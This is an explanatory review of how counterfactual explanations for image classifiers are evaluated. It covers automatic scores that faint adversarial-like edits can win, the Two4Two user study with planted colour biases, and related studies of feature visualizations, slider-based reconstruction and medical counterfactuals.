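### Scores that a useless image can win

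Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested several of these scores on three methods. The first is a plain gradient search, which adjusts the pixels until the decision changes while keeping the total change small. The second guides a similar search with an autoencoder. The third is ECINN, the researchers' own method, which inverts edited features. The gradient search mostly produces faint changes, much like an adversarial attack, and the picture looks the same as before. A good score should therefore rate it below ECINN. On celebrity portraits labelled for makeup, the results were:

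| Score | Gradient search | Guided search | ECINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that changed the predicted class | 96.1% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| Size of the change (lower is better) | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2, times 100 (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID (lower is better) | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Agreement of a second classifier | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

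The gradient search does better on three of the six. The first row doesn't help much either, because nearly all its images changed the class too. This score is nearly meaningless for an invertible classifier with two classes, since the counterfactual formula reaches the other class even in an untrained network.

The size of the change is the sum of the differences between pixels. In one example, the goal was to turn a 7 into a 9. An image that still looked like a 7 scored about ten times better than one that looked like a 9, only because fewer pixels had changed.

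IM1 and IM2 are meant to measure realism using autoencoders. For IM1, two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class, and the first one's error is divided by the second's. IM1 worked on average for handwritten digits, but on faces it was close to 1 for all three methods. IM2 measures how much the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction differs from that of an autoencoder trained on all classes. It gave an almost completely black image a better score than a legible 8, presumably because a black image contains so little to reconstruct.

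IM2 also depends on how researchers scale the pixel values. ECINN did better than the guided search on two common scales, with 0.17 against 0.53 on one and 1.47 against 1.94 on the other. But if one paper reported the guided search on the first scale and another reported ECINN on the second, readers would compare 0.53 with 1.47 and wrongly conclude that the guided search did better. Hvilshøj and colleagues believe such a mismatch partly explains a tenfold difference between two published sets of results.

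The FID ranking of the methods was sensible on faces. On digits, the gradient search had a better FID than ECINN (50 versus 91, where lower is better), although people would have had trouble seeing the target digit in the gradient search's images.

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two scores that are harder to do well on with tiny changes. Both assume that a tiny change that fools one classifier usually won't fool another. The oracle score, in the last row of the table, is the share of counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier assigns to the same class as the classifier being explained. On digits, ECINN scored 93 per cent and the gradient search scored 73. On faces the gap was only 7 points, so many of the faint changes apparently fooled the second classifier too.

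The other proposal, the Label Variation Score, needs images with several labels. It uses one extra classifier per label and measures how much each classifier's prediction changes between the original and the counterfactual. The change is calculated as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If a lipstick classifier's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37, compared with 0.01 if it falls only to 0.8. When ECINN added or removed makeup, the scores were high for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and low for smiling and high cheekbones. On FakeMNIST, the digits with a planted white dot, ECINN's score was high for the dot and zero for the digit.

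This is more informative than a single number because it lists what changed. But like ECINN's heatmaps, it only describes the picture, so a high score for lipstick doesn't prove that the makeup classifier responds to lipstick. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison between methods is also imperfect, because ECINN explained an invertible classifier and the two searches explained an ordinary one.

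The older criteria are still in use. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) evaluates altered brain scans and skin photographs mainly on whether the classifier's decision changes and how closely the image still resembles the original. A faint adversarial change would do well on both. *CounterFlow* (2026) tests its flow-matching counterfactuals on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, whose classes viewers already know how to tell apart.

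Some direct evidence also suggests that automatic scores are a poor substitute for people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated counterfactuals on five qualities, such as how satisfying they were, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic scores. These counterfactuals were tables of changed values, not images. Ratings can also be unreliable, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

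### Animals with planted biases

To measure understanding itself, researchers need to ask people questions about the classifier whose answers are already known. A user study by Sixt and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, seems to be the only one so far to test counterfactuals from an invertible image classifier this way.

Its pictures show the block animals described earlier, which come from a program called Two4Two. Peekies have one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchies have that pair moved outwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Peeky's leg position is at most 0.52 and a Stretchy's is at least 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.52, the two kinds are equally common and their legs don't distinguish them. Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue in that range, so learning colour would help the classifier tell them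 apart. Further from that range, the colours gradually became evenly mixed, so the bias is hard to notice in a random set of pictures.

Block shape, the second bias, correlates with the class only where the legs are already enough to identify the class, so it gives the classifier no extra information. Posture and background are unrelated to the class.

Because the animals are invented, people can't guess the answer from prior knowledge, as they can with digits or faces. A short tutorial is enough to make someone an expert. The pictures are also meant to be hard to explain. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights the animal's body doesn't distinguish between them.

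The biases had to be difficult to find, but not impossible. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on the data set, 30 participants looked for biases in colour and rotation by examining example images. The colour bias was found by 43 per cent and the rotation bias by 47 per cent. Before the later study, Sixt and colleagues tested its new biases on 50 people and kept 43 of the responses. Of those respondents, only 49 per cent recognized that colour mattered, compared with 86 per cent for the legs and 74 per cent for block shape. This left room for an explanation to improve on example images, at least for colour.

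### What the participants saw and did

The main study had 240 participants, 80 for each of three displays. Each display was a grid of 50 images in ten rows and five columns. All three explained the same invertible classifier, so differences in the answers can't come from differences between classifiers.

- The baseline showed ordinary pictures from the data set, sorted by logit into columns from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any classifier.
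- The counterfactual display had the same five columns, but each row showed a single animal, altered along the weight vector to get the score of each column. The original picture was not shown separately.
- The concept display highlighted regions of example images. An algorithm had found recurring patterns of activity in a middle layer of the network, and each row illustrated one pattern.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system, and wrote a sentence to justify each answer. The right answers were "relevant" for legs, colour and block shape, and "irrelevant" for background and posture. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and answering "relevant" every time would score 60.

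Sixt and colleagues considered other tasks. Predicting the classifier's output had proved too difficult for participants in earlier research. Asking participants whether a classifier was fit for use didn't work either, because people in the team's pilot studies approved classifiers they knew to be biased.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, main statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting any data. They predicted that counterfactuals would do better than the baseline and that concepts would do worse. Participants were fluent in English and had a university degree. They had to watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests, and earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers replaced 145 people who failed these tests, skipped a video or dropped out.

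After the experiment, two annotators read the written justifications and excluded 48 more people for copied answers or serious misunderstandings, which left 192. They removed 9 people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the counterfactual display caused some of the misunderstandings, leaving those people out makes it look easier to use than it is.

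### The result

| Attribute | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw counterfactuals got 4.2 of the five answers right on average, and people who saw sorted pictures got 4.0. The P value was 0.441, which means that if the two displays were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 44 per cent of such experiments. The study didn't confirm the prediction that counterfactuals would do better, but with 62 people in one group and 71 in the other, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

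Participants who saw the concept display did much worse than guessing. They expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but the highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal and sometimes the background. About four in five concluded that the background was relevant, and more than half concluded that the legs were not. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34).

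Counterfactuals helped people recognize the role of the legs and colour but made them worse at judging the background. Sixt and colleagues report that all three differences are statistically significant after a correction for eight tests. Their P value for the legs, below 0.001, looks too small, because an exact test on the published counts gives about 0.002 even before the correction. The difference would still be significant after it. More importantly, they had not preregistered these comparisons of individual attributes and noticed the pattern after seeing the data, so it is a good hypothesis for a new study but weaker evidence than the overall result.

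The improvement for colour makes sense because a row of counterfactuals makes the bias easier to see. The same animal changes colour as the score changes, while its position and background stay almost the same. In the baseline, every attribute varies from one picture to the next, so a viewer has to notice that blue animals are somewhat more common on one side. Many participants looked for a strict rule instead. One who saw the baseline noted that there were blue animals of both kinds and reasoned that, if colour mattered, each kind "would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

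Both groups did well on block shape, but they were asked only whether it mattered. Participants who saw the counterfactuals might have done worse if asked how much it mattered, because the counterfactuals exaggerate block shape relative to colour.

### The faint change in the background

Thirteen of the 62 people in the counterfactual group wrongly called the background relevant. In their written answers, 29 of the 62 said they saw no change in the background. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them concluded from it that the background mattered. One of these 12 wrote, "The background color changes in every case", and added that the change was subtle. The other nine thought the change was too slight to count.

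The change was real but small, averaging 0.045 within a row, compared with 0.662 for leg position. Some of the 0.045 may be noise, since the network that measured it had a typical error of about 0.011 on the background.

The size of the change alone didn't explain people's mistakes. The animal's pitch, one angle of its posture, changed by 0.186, or about 18 per cent of its range, compared with 5 per cent for the background. Yet people judged posture about as well with counterfactuals as with the baseline. A slight change of colour over a large, plain area is probably easier to notice than a slight tilt, particularly when the legs also move.

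The change could be an artefact of the method, or it could show that the classifier responds to the background. Sixt and colleagues treat the change as a flaw and call for counterfactuals that alter only relevant attributes. They didn't test the second possibility, so what follows is an inference from their other measurements.

The background affects the classifier's output. When the researchers replaced only the background, the logit typically moved by 0.52, nearly as much as the 0.58 for block shape, which the study counted as relevant. But the direction of the background's effect varies across pictures. A counterfactual for a single picture could shift the background in whichever direction helps change the output for that picture. If so, participants who noticed the shift were right that the background matters to the classifier, even though the study marked their answer as wrong.

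But the background shift was too small to explain much of the change in score. Replacing a background at random changes its value by 0.3 on average. If the effect on the logit is roughly proportional, a shift of 0.045 would move the logit by about 0.08, while the change in the legs would move it by about 5. So even if the background shift reflects a real sensitivity, people who considered the background important overestimated it.

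The shift may not reflect any sensitivity to the background, because the same classifier can have different feature maps, and some of them produce counterfactuals that change the background even when no decision depends on it. Most of the shift therefore seems more likely to be an artefact, but the published data aren't enough to tell. Because a program draws the animals, researchers could test this simply by redrawing each original with only its background shifted, by the same amount as in its counterfactual. If the logit moved in the intended direction in clearly more than half of the pictures, the shift would reflect how the classifier responds to the background.

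*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that counterfactuals avoid changes that are too subtle and ideally alter only one concept each. The Two4Two counterfactuals meet neither condition. They changed legs, colour and block shape together, and the background faintly, so people had to decide which changes were relevant.

### How far the result reaches

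The study used one synthetic data set, one classifier and participants without special expertise. Sixt and colleagues point out that different or more visible biases might have changed the result. They expect a method that does badly on Two4Two to also do badly on photographs where the important features overlap, which is plausible but untested.

The data set may also favour the baseline. Every Two4Two picture shows every attribute, so 50 pictures contain a lot of evidence about each one. If a classifier relied on a watermark that appears in one in 200 photographs, a random grid of 50 would probably not include it, whereas a counterfactual could add it to every row. On the other hand, participants had a list of five attributes to judge, and with real photographs people would have to think of the watermark themselves.

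Each method also had only one display. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), an exploratory study with mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, describes a display in which the user picks an attribute to change, and the image and prediction update. A participant who suspected that the background affected the prediction could then change only the background and see whether the prediction changed. An invertible network doesn't provide this automatically, because someone first has to find a direction in feature space that changes only the background.

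No one seems to have published a replication as of late 2026. Sixt and colleagues released their images, code, classifier and questionnaires, and estimated that repeating both studies would cost about £2,500, or £1,400 to compare a single new method with the baseline. Martin Schuessler, who co-led the study with Sixt, later included it in his dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*. He concludes there that counterfactuals help people discover biases, but that simple examples can be just as effective overall and are easier to produce. He argues that any new explanation method should have to compete with simple examples.

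### Generated images against real ones

Real examples have also compared well with other kinds of generated image. A feature visualization is an image made to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible, usually by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels. Supporters expect such images to isolate what causes the unit to respond. Photographs that activate a "dog eye" unit also contain dog faces, so it is hard to tell from them whether the unit responds to the eye or to the whole face.

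Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 323 crowdworkers. Each participant saw nine reference images for a unit of an ordinary image network, followed by two copies of a photograph with a grey or coloured square covering a different part of each. They then chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. The researchers placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least, which made the difference as clear as possible.

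| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 68% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The first figure is from the paper's abstract; its results section gives 67 per cent.) Feature visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Even without reference images, people did better than chance, probably because they assumed that units respond to prominent objects. Someone who always chose the copy whose square hid the plainer area would have been right 63 per cent of the time.

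The researchers' own scores suggest that the poor results were not due to careless crowdworkers. The difficulty depended more on the unit. People could easily tell what mattered for some units, but for most they did only slightly better than chance.

Feature visualizations show what activates a unit most strongly, while a counterfactual starts from a particular image and shows a change that moves the score. This study therefore doesn't predict how well counterfactuals work. But like the Two4Two study, it tested an explanation that seemed clearly better than ordinary examples, and found little or no advantage when people had to answer questions.

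### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Another way to test understanding is to let people operate the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a task in which a participant sees a target image and a second image, with one slider for each feature that generates the second image. The participant tries to match the target by moving the sliders, which change the second image immediately. People who understand what the sliders do should succeed more often and faster.

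To check that the task measures understanding, the researchers compared models whose interpretability they thought they knew. One had a separate slider for each quantity that had generated the data, such as an object's size or position. Another was an ordinary autoencoder, whose features mix these quantities. A variational autoencoder, which tends to mix them less, came in between. With 15 participants for each data set, the shares of targets matched were:

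| Data | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Known quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Lines and waves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

A more conventional quiz failed to separate the models. Participants judged whether a hidden feature of an image was low, medium or high, using example images for each level. On the lines and waves, they scored 81 per cent with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the known quantities. The reason emerged in interviews with three participants, who said they had compared pictures without trying to work out what the feature meant. One called this "blind trust" in "visual matching". Some of the known quantities were also hard to judge from still pictures. For example, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that hasn't been rotated.

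In any study of explanations, people can give correct answers without having understood anything. The written justifications in the Two4Two study give some protection against this, since readers can check whether a participant had a sensible reason.

Ross and colleagues then used their task on handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true quantities. With five features, participants matched 38 per cent of the targets using an autoencoder and 73 per cent using a model trained with labels so that the digit's identity had its own control. Ten other people thought aloud as they worked, and all of them found the second model easier to understand. They often gave its sliders the same names, such as rotation or thickness. With the autoencoder, many gave up looking for meanings and moved each slider until the match improved.

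None of these models was exactly invertible, and none was a classifier. The task would be hard to apply to a flow, because a flow has as many features as the image has pixels. Even small digit images would need 784 sliders, which is far too many. But one could use the task on the 22 handwriting features that GIN learned, whose meanings the researchers had judged only by looking at them. Showing that people can rebuild digits with those 22 sliders would be much better evidence that the features are readable.

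### Other studies of counterfactuals

Experiments with counterfactuals from other kinds of model have given mixed results. An early study, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), used them to teach people to tell similar birds apart. When learners chose the wrong species, they saw a counterfactual explanation, a heatmap or no explanation. Learners shown counterfactuals did better than those shown no explanation, but only at a confidence level of 87 per cent, below the usual 95. The confidence level for the comparison with the heatmap was 51 per cent, which is practically no evidence of a difference. The experiment also tested how well people learned to identify birds, not how well they understood the classifier.

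*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals with interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. Only the interval version improved people's understanding significantly compared with no explanation. The participants saw feature values in sentences, tables or charts, so the result may not apply to images. If it does, showing several altered images that get the same decision might help more than showing one, because people could see how much further a feature can change before the decision changes.

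Medical researchers have begun to show explanations to experts, mostly counterfactuals from diffusion models. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists looked at series of tissue images that changed step by step from one class to another. They ticked the features they recognized in the first and last image of each series, such as signs of a particular type of tumour. The largest survey had 52 series. This method can show whether the changes correspond to features that pathologists have a name for, but it doesn't test whether the pathologists could afterwards predict the classifier's decisions or find a fault in it.

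In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed three retinal images at a time, for up to 20 seconds, and tried to pick out the generated one. This test measures realism, which matters because doctors are unlikely to learn much from an image that looks wrong to them. But a generator could pass it perfectly while changing details that the classifier ignores. To test understanding, researchers could train a classifier on medical images with a planted cue, as Sixt and colleagues did with their animal images. They could then check whether doctors find the cue more often with counterfactuals than with a sorted set of real scans.
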